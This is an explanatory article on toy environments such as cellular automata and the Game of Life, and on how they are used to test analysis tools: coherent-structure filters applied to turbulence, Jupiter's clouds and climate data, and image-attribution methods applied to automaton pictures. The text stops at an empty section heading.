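# Toy environments for testing automated analysis of simulated systems

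## What toy environments are and why they are used

A toy environment is a simulated system simple enough that researchers know all of its rules, and often know the right answer to a question about it in advance. They use toy environments to test analysis tools, which are procedures that take data from a system and return a description of its parts, causes or rules. Examples include a filter that picks out storms in weather records and a program that infers from measurements which genes switch on which others. An interpretability method is an analysis tool for finding out how a trained neural network produces its outputs.

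For most systems that people want to analyse, nobody knows the correct explanation. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) made this point about brains. Many neuroscientists hope that bigger recordings and better algorithms will explain how brains process information, but they could not tell whether the algorithms' explanations were correct. Jonas and Kording therefore tried popular neuroscience methods on an old microprocessor, which engineers understand at every level. Toy environments also let researchers test methods on a system that is already understood, usually one much simpler than a microprocessor.

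### Cellular automata

Many toy environments are cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. All the cells update together in discrete steps, following one fixed rule that depends only on nearby cells. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata*, four choices specify almost any cellular automaton: the grid, the possible states, which cells count as neighbours, and the rule that determines a cell's next state from its neighbourhood.

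The elementary cellular automata are the simplest family that people study much. They have a single row of cells, two states (0 and 1), and a rule under which a cell's next state depends on the cell itself and the one on either side. Three two-state cells can form 2³ = 8 patterns. A rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Stephen Wolfram, who surveyed them in the 1980s, numbered each rule by writing its eight outputs in a fixed order and reading them as a binary number. Rule 110 has the outputs 01101110, which is 110 in decimal:

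| Left, middle and right cell now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle cell at the next step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To run the rule by hand, take a row of eight cells and treat everything beyond the two ends as 0:

```
start    0 0 0 1 0 1 1 0
step 1   0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0
step 2   0 1 1 0 0 0 1 0
```

In the starting row, the neighbourhoods of the eight cells from left to right are 000, 000, 001, 010, 101, 011, 110 and 100. The table maps these to 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which is the row at step 1. The neighbourhoods in that row are 000, 001, 011, 111, 111, 111, 110 and 100, which give the row at step 2. The 1s in the middle of the block have become 0s, because 111 is the only pattern with a 1 in the middle that produces a 0.

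The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. Each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each step, a dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live, and a live cell stays live if two or three are. Every other cell dies or stays dead.

The best-known pattern in the Game of Life is the glider, which has five live cells. Here `#` marks a live cell and `.` a dead one:

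```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At step 0 the topmost live cell has only one live neighbour, so it dies. The dead cell at the left end of the second row has three, so it comes alive. After two steps the pattern is a mirror image of the original, and after four it returns to its original shape, one cell down and one cell to the right. The rule only switches cells on and off in place, and includes no concept of gliders or movement.

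### What makes these worlds good for testing

When researchers know a system's rule, they can check whether a tool's output is correct, and they have a good chance of tracing an error to its cause. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, chose their test worlds for this reason. They wanted to know why neural networks often predict data well without capturing the process behind it, which is hard to study when nobody knows the process. In their worlds, a cell's next state depends on its current state (two possibilities) and its number of live neighbours (nine possibilities, from zero to eight). A rule is therefore a table of 18 entries, and there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible rules, including the Game of Life. Guo and Liu reserved half of the rules for training and the other half for testing, so they could be certain that every test rule was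 new to the network.

Researchers can also observe everything in a toy environment. When an explanation of a brain falls short, the analyst can always blame an input that nobody recorded. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that full observation rules this out, so if the explanation is still incomplete, the method of analysis may be at fault.

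Toy environments can also be repeated exactly. *CellARC* (Lžičař, 2025) is a set of puzzles built from one-dimensional automata by a program that produces identical puzzles, bit for bit, whenever someone reruns it from the same seed (the number that fixes its random choices). Repetition is most useful when researchers can also intervene freely. If they flip one cell and rerun the world from the same start, every difference between the two runs is an effect of that flip, a test no biologist can do with a living cell. Researchers can also control what a network learns from. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) hid the outputs of chosen entries in an automaton's rule table from a network throughout its training. The network could learn them only indirectly, since a wrong guess about a hidden cell led to errors in visible cells at later steps.

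Toy environments can supply practically unlimited data. Even an 8 × 8 grid of two-state cells has 2⁶⁴ starting positions, about 18 quintillion. Researchers can also adjust the difficulty. Guo and Liu used four levels: the Game of Life alone, new runs of rules from the training half, rules from the held-back half, and held-back rules with part of the evidence missing. Lžičař varied the number of colours, the size of the neighbourhood, and how much of each test question the worked examples already covered. A small transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) predicted 58.0% of cells correctly on puzzles like those in its training set and 32.4% on the hardest ones. Some of that drop may be due to the mix of rules rather than difficulty, because 86.8% of the hardest puzzles came from a single family of rules, compared with about 24% of the training puzzles.

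The behaviour of these worlds is not obvious from their rules, and they would be of little use if it were. The R-pentomino, another five-cell pattern in the Game of Life, takes 1,103 steps to settle down and leaves 116 live cells. A small change to a rule can also change the kind of behaviour it produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tabulates the eight rules that differ from rule 110 in one entry, and none of them belongs to the same broad class of behaviour as rule 110. Some die out or freeze into repeating patterns, and others look random. Mathematicians have also proved that rule 110 and the Game of Life can each carry out any computation that a computer can, given a suitable starting pattern. As a result, no general procedure can decide, for every starting pattern, whether the Game of Life will eventually die out.

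Knowing the rule of Conway's Game of Life is different from knowing its patterns. Conway's group already knew the rule when Richard Guy found the glider in 1969, while they were trying to follow the R-pentomino. A test that asks a tool to recover the rule therefore has an exact answer key, but a test that asks for the important patterns relies on a catalogue that people compiled largely by watching. If a tool returns something outside that catalogue, it may be wrong or it may have found something new.

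### The truth about the world and the truth about the network

Once a neural network has learned to predict a toy world, an analyst could be right or wrong about two things: the rule that produced the data and the computation the network performs. These can differ even when the network predicts well.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits generated with Newton's laws. It predicted the orbits accurately, but when they trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, the forces followed no sensible law, and the implied law changed depending on which part of the data they used. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) varied how many past positions a network could use on a simpler version of the task. When the network had two, a linear formula recovered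 the force from its internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999 (1 is a perfect fit). When it had 100, the R² for force dropped to about 0.9, but the R² for the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit was about 0.998. Although the simulated world was Newtonian in both cases, one network seems to have worked with forces and the other with ellipses, and the one with ellipses made better long-range predictions.

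An interpretability method that returned "ellipses" for the 100-position network would probably be correct, but an examiner with only Newton's law as the answer key would mark it wrong. Some uncertainty remains because an R² of 0.9 is still high, so each network held a rough version of the other quantity. As Vafa and colleagues point out, such readouts cannot settle which of several recoverable quantities a network uses. The simulator provides the truth about the simulated world without extra work, but establishing what the network computes takes separate work unless someone built it to perform a known computation.

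### Transferring a tool and transferring a finding

Saying that a toy result "generalises" can mean either that the method also works on another system or that a fact found about the toy environment is also true of that system. To separate the two, Lindsay imagines two animals of different species that perform the same task. A good analysis tool should reveal something about both animals, even if it reveals that they do the task differently.

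Guo and Liu's experiments contain an example of each. They had a trained diffusion model, a network that generates data by starting from random noise and removing it in stages, generate eight future frames either all together or in order, with each frame frozen before later frames built on it. Freezing raised the share of completely correct predictions from 42.2% to 99.9% for the Game of Life, but made almost no difference for simulated billiard balls (99.2% against 100%). Guo and Liu's explanation is that a freely moving ball's later position can be calculated directly from its present position and velocity, whereas the Game of Life has to go through every step. Their method of comparison, keeping the trained network fixed and changing only the order of generation, gave a usable answer in both worlds, although the finding that freezing matters a great deal did not transfer.

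### What a failure or a success shows

If a tool gives the wrong answer in a toy environment, any claim that it works on systems in general, or on all systems of a broad kind that includes the environment, is false as stated. There is seldom reason to expect the tool to do better on a more complicated system.

The exception is a failure that the toy itself caused. A tool built for smoothly varying quantities might fail on a grid of zeros and ones but still work well on ocean temperatures. Lindsay's condition for a fair test is that the test system must not violate the tool's assumptions, though it need not resemble the eventual target in every other way. A task in a toy environment can also be impossible. In Guo and Liu's worlds, about a third of unfiltered runs depended on a rule entry that never appeared in the observed frames, so no method could have worked out the continuation from those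 frames alone. They filtered these runs out of the main tests because including them would have understated the networks' ability.

A success is weaker evidence than a failure. It shows that the tool can work under conditions like the toy's, which usually means complete data, no measurement error, a small system and a rule that never changes. How much it raises confidence that the tool will work on a harder system depends on how easily a bad tool could have passed, so an easy test is more useful for rejecting tools than for certifying them. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the tools that would work on the harder system pass the toy test, and so do 60% of those that would not. A pass then multiplies the odds that a tool will work on the harder system by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and a failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.40, or one eighth.

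Lindsay also worries that an analyst who knows the correct answer can steer towards it without noticing and then credit the tool, and that tidy hand-made data favour tools that find the simple mechanisms people already had in mind. Lindsay would rather test tools on trained networks whose workings nobody knows yet, and judge a tool by whether its account of the network holds up in new experiments. This is a reasonable precaution, but a wrong account can sometimes make a correct prediction, so checking against a known rule is stricter. The worry is most serious when the same people build the toy, choose the tool and judge the output. Hiding the answer from whoever runs the tool would remove much of it.

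### Complex adaptive systems

Many of the systems that researchers ultimately hope to analyse are complex adaptive systems. *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006) defines these as systems of many components, or agents, that adapt or learn as they interact. The agents act simultaneously and exchange signals, and what each one does depends on the signals it receives. They also combine groups of rules into reusable routines and change over time, mostly in ways that improve their performance. A financial market is an example, since traders revise their strategies in response to prices that other traders' strategies helped to set. The immune system is another, and the Santa Fe Institute's *complex adaptive system* entry adds the nervous system and whole societies. The cells of the Game of Life also act simultaneously and respond to their neighbours, but they never adapt, because their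 rule is fixed. Researchers disagree about how far results from such fixed worlds carry over to systems whose parts keep changing their behaviour.

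## Filters that find moving patterns, from cellular automata to climate data

Researchers have applied one kind of analysis tool to systems ranging from elementary cellular automata to simulated weather. The tool looks for coherent structures, which are localised patterns that persist and stand out from their background, such as a glider in the Game of Life or a vortex in a fluid. Researchers could check its results on automata against mathematical analyses of the rules, but for weather they could compare them only with other people's working definitions of a storm.

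One-dimensional automata also have moving patterns, which researchers call particles. Particles travel through domains, the regular stretches of background. Some of the particles in rule 110 are more than twenty cells wide. To find particles automatically, researchers used to work out what a rule's domains looked like and then design a filter by hand for that rule. In *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems*, Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues (2005) introduced two filters, local sensitivity and local statistical complexity, that need no such preparation.

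### Local sensitivity

Local sensitivity measures how much a small change at one point alters the future. To score a cell, the program replaces a small patch around it with a different pattern and runs the automaton forward. At each step it counts the cells that differ from the unaltered run and divides by the number that the change could have reached by then. It averages these fractions over the steps, repeats the process for every other pattern that could fill the patch, and averages the results to get a score between 0 and 1.

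A small example uses rule 110, a patch of one cell and two steps. Take the run of rule 110 from the previous section and flip the fourth cell of its starting row:

```
          unaltered          fourth cell flipped
start     0 0 0 1 0 1 1 0    0 0 0 0 0 1 1 0
step 1    0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0    0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0    2 cells differ
step 2    0 1 1 0 0 0 1 0    0 0 0 1 1 0 1 0    4 cells differ
```

A flip can reach three cells after one step and five after two, so the score is the average of 2/3 and 4/5, or about 0.73. Flipping the sixth cell instead changes one cell at step 1 and three at step 2, which gives about 0.47. By this measure, the fourth cell has more influence on what happens next. For their pictures of elementary automata, Shalizi and colleagues used a patch of three cells and ran the automaton for ten steps, or thirty for rule 146.

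They wanted to find "autonomous objects", their term for patterns that drive what happens around them. A change inside a domain usually disappears or stays confined, while a change to a particle can destroy it, move it or turn it into another type, so particles should score higher than domains.

The filter cannot distinguish between cells in some automata. In rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. A flip spreads in the same shape whatever surrounds it, so every cell gets the same score. Shalizi and colleagues confirmed this for rule 90 and five similar rules. The user also has to choose the size of the patch. A patch that is too small picks up meaningless fluctuations, and one that is too large blurs the picture. The filter is supposed to need no prior knowledge, but it therefore works best when the user roughly knows the size of the structures. Shalizi and colleagues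 concede that this may look self-defeating but point out that varying the patch size can reveal structures at different scales.

The greater obstacle to using local sensitivity outside simulations is that it requires rerunning the system many times with changes, which is impossible with only a recording of the atmosphere.

### Local statistical complexity

Local statistical complexity requires only observations of the system. It measures how much information about the past is needed to best predict what happens near a given point.

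The calculation starts from light cones, a term from relativity. A cell's past light cone contains all the earlier cells that could have affected it, and its future light cone contains all the later cells that it could affect. In an elementary cellular automaton, influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so the past light cone contains three cells from one step earlier, five from two steps earlier, and so on.

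The program records which future light cones followed each past light cone in a run. It then groups the pasts that give the same probabilities for what follows. Suppose a certain future followed past A in 70 cases out of 100, past B in 68 and past C in 20. The difference between A and B is small enough to be explained by chance, so they go into one group, and C goes into another. Shalizi and colleagues used a standard statistical test (chi-squared, at the 5% level) to decide when two pasts differ. With enough data, the procedure converges on the correct groups.

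These groups are the local causal states. Two pasts a and b belong to the same state when P(future | a) = P(future | b). The states are the coarsest grouping that loses no information about the future. Despite their name, they capture only prediction, because the program never intervenes in the system to see what happens.

Each point then gets a score that depends on how common its state is:

C = −log₂ P(state)

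A point scores −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit if half of all points are in its state, and −log₂(1/64) = 6 bits if only one in 64 is. If higher scores are drawn darker, a rare particle appears dark against a pale, common domain.

A field that never changes scores 0 everywhere, and so does a field of independent coin flips. In both cases every past predicts the same thing, so there is only one state, with probability 1, and −log₂ 1 = 0. High scores occur only between these extremes, where different pasts predict different things.

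The score measures rarity, so it depends on the whole run. Early in a run of rule 110 there are many particles, and the background looks murky. As particles disappear, the remaining ones become rarer and stand out more clearly. Shalizi and colleagues therefore recommend waiting until the early disorder has passed, and suggest that local sensitivity may be more useful before then.

### What the filters found in automata

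Both filters made the particles of rules 110 and 54 visible, although the two rules have different domains and particles. A hand-made filter for rule 54 already existed, but it would have produced nonsense on rule 110. The hand analysis of rule 54 had also identified a subtle kind of particle, a slight shift in the rhythm of the repeating background, which is hard to see in the raw picture. Local statistical complexity showed this particle clearly without using any information from the earlier analysis, which is good evidence that the filter works.

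Rules 22 and 146 were a harder test because their raw pictures look almost the same, and both seem disordered. Under local sensitivity, rule 22 is nearly uniform because every point strongly influences the future, and there are no separate objects. Rule 146 has domains with wandering walls between them. The walls have low sensitivity because the chaotic domains on either side determine how they move, but they have high complexity because predicting them takes more information than predicting the domains.

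One filter can therefore score a structure high while the other scores it low. On rule 110, the correlation between their scores was 0.014, which means they had almost no linear relationship. Someone who checked only whether particles showed up in the pictures would pass both filters and miss this difference. Shalizi and colleagues compared pictures with earlier analyses and did not count how many particles each filter caught or missed, so their results on these rules are better evidence that the filters reveal the right kinds of structure than that they are accurate.

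Shalizi and colleagues also tried a two-dimensional automaton with four colours, numbered 0 to 3. A cell changes to the next colour when at least two of its neighbours already have it, and 0 follows 3. From a random start, rotating spiral waves form and take over the grid. For comparison, they used a traditional method from physics, the order parameter, a quantity chosen to describe the kind of order in a material. Their order parameter was the direction in which the wave travels at each cell. From it they calculated a "free energy" that is high where the direction changes abruptly, as it does at the centres of spirals and the walls between them.

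Local statistical complexity had a correlation of 0.690 with this free energy. Local sensitivity was almost uncorrelated with either (−0.006 with complexity and −0.008 with free energy). Sensitivity was highest at the spiral centres and lowest at the walls, whereas the other two measures were highest at the walls.

The correlation of 0.690 is weaker support for the filter than it may appear, because it cannot independently confirm both the filter and the order parameter used to judge it. Shalizi and colleagues constructed the order parameter themselves after another candidate had given poor results, then took the strong correlation as a sign that they had found the right one.

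### What was supposed to carry over

Shalizi and colleagues expected their filters to work on very different kinds of systems because the filters require no assumptions about what the structures look like. They called this "a hypothesis rather than a theorem" and proposed testing whether the filters find the structures already known in some systems, and whether the structures they find in other systems are useful for building higher-level models.

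*A Physics-Based Approach to Unsupervised Discovery of Coherent Structures in Spatiotemporal Systems* (2017) has the same goal. It finds structures in cellular automata and then outlines "the path from them to climate data". In both cases, only the method is meant to carry over, not facts about automata such as the width of rule 110's particles.

Rupe and Crutchfield (2018) changed the method before it was applied to climate data. In *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures*, they objected that local statistical complexity only helps a person recognise structures by eye and cannot tell one type from another. Its formula gives two equally common states the same score, even if one belongs to a particle and the other to a wall. Rupe and Crutchfield instead labelled each point with its state. A domain then appears as a regular tiling of labels, and a coherent structure is a localised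 break in the tiling.

On elementary cellular automata, their results closely matched those of an older approach that Crutchfield had developed with James Hanson. The older approach included ways to prove that a pattern is a domain of a given rule, so the comparison had a mathematical basis that was not available for any later test in this line of work.

### Why real-valued data needed clustering

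An automaton has a small number of possible past light cones, and they recur often, so a program can count what followed each one. Wind speeds and temperatures are real numbers, so no past light cone in such data repeats exactly, and the program has only one recorded future for each.

Rupe, Kumar and colleagues (2019) solved this in *DisCo* (short for "Discovery of Coherent Structures") by first grouping similar light cones into clusters. Their software represents each light cone as a list of numbers. On a two-dimensional grid where influence spreads one cell per step, a past light cone going back three steps has 1 + 9 + 25 + 49 = 84 numbers. The software clusters past and future light cones separately, then counts how often each past cluster comes before each future cluster. It then merges past clusters that predict the same futures, much as the automaton version merged individual pasts.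 The merged clusters are approximate local causal states.

This assumes that similar pasts have similar futures, which the automaton version did not need to assume. The assumption is plausible for a smooth flow over a short time, but much less so for an automaton, where flipping one cell can change several others within two steps. The success on automata therefore provided no evidence about this part of the new method.

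The choice of clustering algorithm also mattered. K-means divides the data into a number of clusters set by the user, assigning each point to the nearest cluster centre. DBSCAN finds dense regions separated by sparser ones, allows clusters of any shape, and determines the number of clusters itself. DBSCAN seemed likely to do better, because K-means has to produce its fixed number of clusters even where the data have no natural divisions, and may therefore separate two light cones that are almost the same.

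K-means worked in practice, but DBSCAN did not. On simulated turbulence, DBSCAN picked out details of the background flow, but none of the settings Rupe and colleagues tried gave the vortices their own states. On climate data, it usually labeled most points as noise or put them all into one cluster. Some settings produced around a thousand clusters, most containing about one light cone each.

They explain that the light cones of a complex flow do not form separate clusters. DBSCAN also applies the same density threshold everywhere, and water vapour is much more uniform near the poles than in the tropics, so a threshold that suits one region is wrong for the other. Dense regions are also hard to detect when each point is a list of 84 or more numbers. K-means seems to divide the whole space into roughly even pieces, which is reasonable if there are no gaps to find.

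Real fluids also required the user to choose more settings. An automaton's rule fixes how fast influence can spread, and so how wide a light cone is. In a fluid the strict limit is the speed of sound, but vortices drift far more slowly, so in practice the user picks a speed. Higher speeds bring out coarser structures. The user also chooses the number of clusters and how much weight to give older data. Rupe and colleagues report that nearly all settings gave a physically valid picture at some level of detail. This is convenient for exploring data but makes the method harder to test, because few outputs would count as wrong. *Mechanisms and Pathways of Extreme Events in Partially Observed Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2026), which also uses clustering, sensibly recommends changing the inputs, the preprocessing and the number of clusters to see whether the groups and their interpretation stay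 the same.

### Vortices in turbulence and on Jupiter

In 2019, Rupe and colleagues first tried DisCo on simulated two-dimensional turbulence. The data gave the vorticity, or how fast the fluid spins, at each point. Each past light cone went back 14 steps and contained 4,495 numbers. With four clusters, the vortices stood out against a single background state. Using ten clusters and giving less weight to older data also revealed structure in the flow between the vortices.

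They compared the result by eye with two specialised methods for finding vortices. DisCo marked vortices that both methods had found, others that only one had found, and some that neither had. It is impossible to say whether these last ones are discoveries or mistakes, because even vortices have no generally accepted rigorous definition. The equations of the simulated fluid are fully known, but they do not settle which structures count as vortices.

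The next test used real observations, a ten-day video of Jupiter's clouds from NASA's Cassini spacecraft. DisCo's only input was the brightness of the clouds. It captured a row of smaller vortices well, and some of the boundaries between its states followed jet streams that a specialised method had already located. The Great Red Spot, a larger vortex, came out less cleanly than the vortices in the turbulence simulation, though with a similar nested pattern of states.

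All of these comparisons were visual. Rupe, Kashinath and colleagues (2023) added a quantitative comparison in *Unsupervised Discovery of Extreme Weather Events Using Universal Representations of Emergent Organization*. When two-dimensional turbulence dies down, vortices that spin in the same direction merge, and the number of vortices falls in proportion to t^(−ν), where t is time. Earlier studies had estimated ν to be between 0.71 and 0.75. They counted the vortices that the local causal states marked and got 0.91.

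Over a tenfold increase in time, the number of vortices falls by a factor of about 5.1 to 5.6 under the accepted values, and about 8.1 under the method's value of 0.91. Rupe and colleagues attribute the gap to a few vortices that the method eventually mislabelled as background, which removed them from the count even though they hadn't merged. They emphasise that the counts fit this type of curve very well. That is a real success, but the method clearly missed the rate, which was the part with a known value. The accepted range is also an imperfect reference, because it comes from vortex counts that used hand-made thresholds.

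### From water vapour to hurricanes

The climate tests used output from CAM5.1, a computer model of the global atmosphere. In their largest run, reported in 2019, Rupe and colleagues used DisCo to turn 580 gigabytes of climate data into 89.5 terabytes of light cones and process them in 6.6 minutes on 1,024 nodes of a supercomputer.

The scientific result was less impressive. The researchers wanted a mask, a map that labels every point as hurricane, atmospheric river (a long, narrow band of moist air) or background. They gave DisCo only the amount of water vapour at each point. Hurricanes and atmospheric rivers were visible in the output, but no set of states was unique to them, so the researchers could not produce the mask. They wrote that using water vapour alone would amount to describing a hurricane as a local concentration of moisture. Hurricanes also rotate and have warm, low-pressure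 centres, and the light cones covered too few time steps to capture much rotation.

In 2023, Rupe and colleagues gave the method better data by calculating integrated vapour transport, which measures how much water vapour the wind carries past each point. This time, one set of states appeared almost exclusively where there was a hurricane, and highlighting those states produced a hurricane tracker. Atmospheric rivers were still hard to isolate. For a broader search, the researchers used water vapour and wind as separate inputs. This produced a uniform background state, and they treated everything outside it as a possible extreme weather event.

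They compared the broader search with TECA, software that climate scientists use to detect such events by applying thresholds to quantities such as temperature and pressure. The broader search marked 82% of the points that TECA marked as a hurricane or an atmospheric river. This figure combines both kinds of event and does not measure the accuracy of the hurricane tracker, whose match with hurricanes was judged by eye. In a later review, *On Principles of Emergent Organization*, Rupe and Crutchfield (2023) make the stronger claim that the 2023 work demonstrates agreement between the tracker's hurricanes and the climate scientists' specialised methods.

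### Why agreement with TECA is weaker evidence

TECA is a set of rules of thumb, and there is no objective definition of an extreme weather event to check them against. The thresholds for hurricanes can differ between climate models. In the data that Rupe and colleagues used, TECA's method for detecting atmospheric rivers mislabeled a hurricane as an atmospheric river, and its developer confirmed the error.

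Errors of this kind make the 82% hard to interpret. If, for example, 10 of every 100 points that TECA marks are mistakes, a method that marks 82 of the 100 has found between 72 and 82 of the 90 genuine ones, or 80% to 91%. The figure also ignores any storm that TECA missed. It doesn't account for false alarms either, so a method that marked the entire planet would score 100%.

Two methods can also agree for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Towards Unsupervised Segmentation of Extreme Weather Events* (Rupe, Kashinath and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of neural networks that were trained on TECA's labels and then matched them more than 97% of the time. This mostly showed that the networks could copy TECA. The local causal states were found without TECA's labels, so their agreement with TECA is more informative. However, the input was vapour transport, which climate scientists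 already use to study hurricanes and atmospheric rivers, so some of the agreement may come from the choice of input rather than the method.

A researcher who doubted the filter's results for rule 54 could use the rule to work out whether a supposed particle was really there, but there is no comparable way to settle whether a disputed storm in climate data is real.

Rupe and colleagues looked for support that did not depend on TECA. Many of the areas that their method marked matched no known type of event, so they checked whether extreme rainfall tended to occur there. Neither method used rainfall data. The table gives the percentage of extreme rainfall events that fell inside the marked areas over three months of simulated weather:

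| Rainfall extremes | Whole globe: causal states | Whole globe: TECA | Tropics: causal states | Tropics: TECA | Outside the tropics: causal states | Outside the tropics: TECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 90th percentile | 45.0 | 11.0 | 61.7 | 0.5 | 40.8 | 23.3 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 58.1 | 27.3 | 69.5 | 1.43 | 57.8 | 43.3 |
| Above the 99.9th percentile | 75.3 | 21.8 | 76.7 | 2.73 | 77.8 | 51.3 |

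The comparison with TECA is uneven because TECA looks for only two types of event, and its method for atmospheric rivers deliberately leaves out the tropics. The trend within the causal-state columns is more convincing: the share of extremes that fall inside the marked areas rises steadily with severity, both in the tropics and outside them. If the marked areas had nothing to do with rain, that share would be about the same for moderate and severe extremes.

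The evidence doesn't quite support Rupe and colleagues' conclusion that the unfamiliar structures are new kinds of extreme weather event. Moist air and wind help to produce heavy rain, so almost any method that marks unusual combinations of the two should catch much of it. A fairer comparison than TECA would be a simple threshold on the same data that marks an equally large area. If the causal states caught much more extreme rain than this threshold did, that would show that the light cones help.

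The method may handle changes in resolution better than threshold-based rules for detecting hurricanes and atmospheric rivers, which often stop working properly when the resolution changes. Rupe and colleagues averaged the data over blocks of four by four grid points, a simple form of the coarse-graining also used on automata, and the overall picture of events and background looked much the same. This comparison was visual too, and the states in the coarse data differed from those in the fine data.

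### Other checks and recent work

Prediction is another way to test the method without agreed labels, because local causal states are supposed to keep everything in the past that helps predict the future. *Spacetime Autoencoders Using Local Causal States* (Rupe and Crutchfield, 2020) extends the use of these states from labelling data to forecasting it, and presents preliminary results. Outsiders can also test the climate work directly, since Rupe and colleagues have published their code, data and the TECA output they used for comparison. The files include a small turbulence example that runs on a laptop.

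Other groups look for similar structures with different tools. *A Statistical Learning Approach to Mediterranean Cyclones* (2025) uses topic models, which are usually used to sort documents by theme. It describes an earlier study that treated snapshots of a turbulent flow as documents and found "topics" that corresponded to coherent structures. Because that study used single snapshots, its model had no information about how the flow changed over time, whereas light cones include that information.

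*What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) returns to simpler systems and applies causal states to spin models, in which each site in a row is a tiny magnet that points up or down. Researchers can derive the main causal states of these models mathematically, so errors in estimates made from data would be easy to detect.

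## Image-explanation methods tested on cellular automata pictures

Attribution methods analyse a neural network that has learned to classify images, whereas the filters in the previous section analyse a system's behaviour directly. For a given image, an attribution method scores how much each pixel or region contributed to the network's output, and people usually view the scores as a heat map over the image. A doctor might use the heat map to check that a network responded to a lesion and not to a mark left by the scanner.

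Heat maps are hard to check because nobody knows which pixels a network trained on photographs really uses. Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*, tried to avoid this problem by training networks on pictures made by cellular automata, so that they could choose where to put the pattern in each picture.

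### How attribution methods score an image

Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. This rate of change is called the gradient, and saliency uses its size. Input × gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images from a blank one to the real one, then multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation trace the output back through the layers and discard negative signals. Guided backpropagation also ignores any unit that the image did not activate.

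Perturbation methods alter the image and measure how the output changes. Occlusion covers one patch at a time. Feature permutation swaps pixel values between images. LIME hides random combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the results.

These methods can give different scores even for a trivial network. Suppose the input has two pixels, a and b, and the output is 2a + 0.5b. For an image with a = 0 and b = 1, the saliency scores are 2 for a and 0.5 for b. Input × gradient gives 0 and 0.5, as does occlusion if it replaces pixels with zeros. Both results are correct, because saliency measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, while the other two methods measure how much each pixel's current value adds to the output.

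### Teaching networks to recognise an automaton

Lei and colleagues started each picture with a random row of cells and applied one rule repeatedly, placing each new row below the last. The network had to distinguish these pictures from controls, which the researchers made by shuffling the cells of automaton pictures. Both kinds therefore had the same number of cells in each state, so the network could not separate them by overall brightness.

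Lei and colleagues used three convolutional neural networks already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection: VGG19, ResNet18 and GoogleNet. Such networks pass small filters over an image, so they should suit automata, whose rules also concern small neighbourhoods. Lei and colleagues either fine-tuned the networks, changing only the final layers, or retrained every layer.

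To find out how complicated a rule the networks could learn, they defined a measure called latent space entropy:

S = (1 + k) ln n

Here n is the number of states, k is the number of neighbours that affect a cell, and S is the natural logarithm of the number of entries in the rule's table. An elementary automaton has n = 2 and k = 2, so its table has 8 entries and S = 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08.

Lei and colleagues tested five randomly chosen rules for each combination of two to six states and up to 20 neighbours. The networks learned rules with low S easily, began to fail as S approached 10, and soon did no better than chance. When every layer was retrained, the networks still failed, but at higher values of S. At S = 10, a rule's table has about 22,000 entries. A picture of 224 × 224 cells contains about 50,000 updates, so each entry appears only about twice. A program given the rule could still check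 every update and classify the pictures almost perfectly, so the failure was due to the networks and their training.

S depends only on the table's size, so rule 204, which copies each row unchanged and produces vertical stripes, has the same S (about 2.08) as rule 30, which produces a pattern that looks random. Fine-tuned VGG19 fell short of perfect accuracy on four elementary rules, all from the class that can produce chaotic patterns. *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity* (2019) had found a similar weakness when it compared ResNet-18 with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the image. On four chaotic elementary rules, including rule 30, the ideal observer was about three times as sensitive to faint versions of the pattern as ResNet-18.

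### Competing patterns and shortcuts

A network that finds an easy cue may never learn the harder pattern its designers intended. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) defines shortcut learning as a preference for simple, potentially misleading cues that do not generalise well beyond the training data. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) give the example of a set of X-rays in which every one with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network would learn to look for the cross. An attribution map that highlighted the cross would be correct, but a person expecting to see a tumour might call it bad.

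Lei and colleagues studied shortcuts by joining two automaton pictures side by side. The left part followed one rule and the right part another, and either part alone was enough to identify the picture. They paired rules with different values of S, from 3.47 to 18.02, and split the pictures 50:50 or 80:20.

When one rule was much easier than the other, GoogleNet was about as accurate as it would have been on the easier rule alone, even when that rule filled only a fifth of the picture. When the rules were similarly difficult, it was less accurate than on the easier rule alone. VGG19 and ResNet18 behaved similarly. Lei and colleagues concluded that shortcut learning is unavoidable in convolutional networks, a broad claim given that they tested only three networks on one family of pictures. They also used a network's accuracy to infer which rule it had learned. Shuffling the easier half of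 the test pictures and measuring how much accuracy fell would have been more direct.

Another experiment shuffled everything outside a central square. For rules with S = 2.08, GoogleNet did almost as well as before until the square had nearly vanished, but for rules with S = 7.62, it got steadily worse as the square shrank.

### The four quadrants

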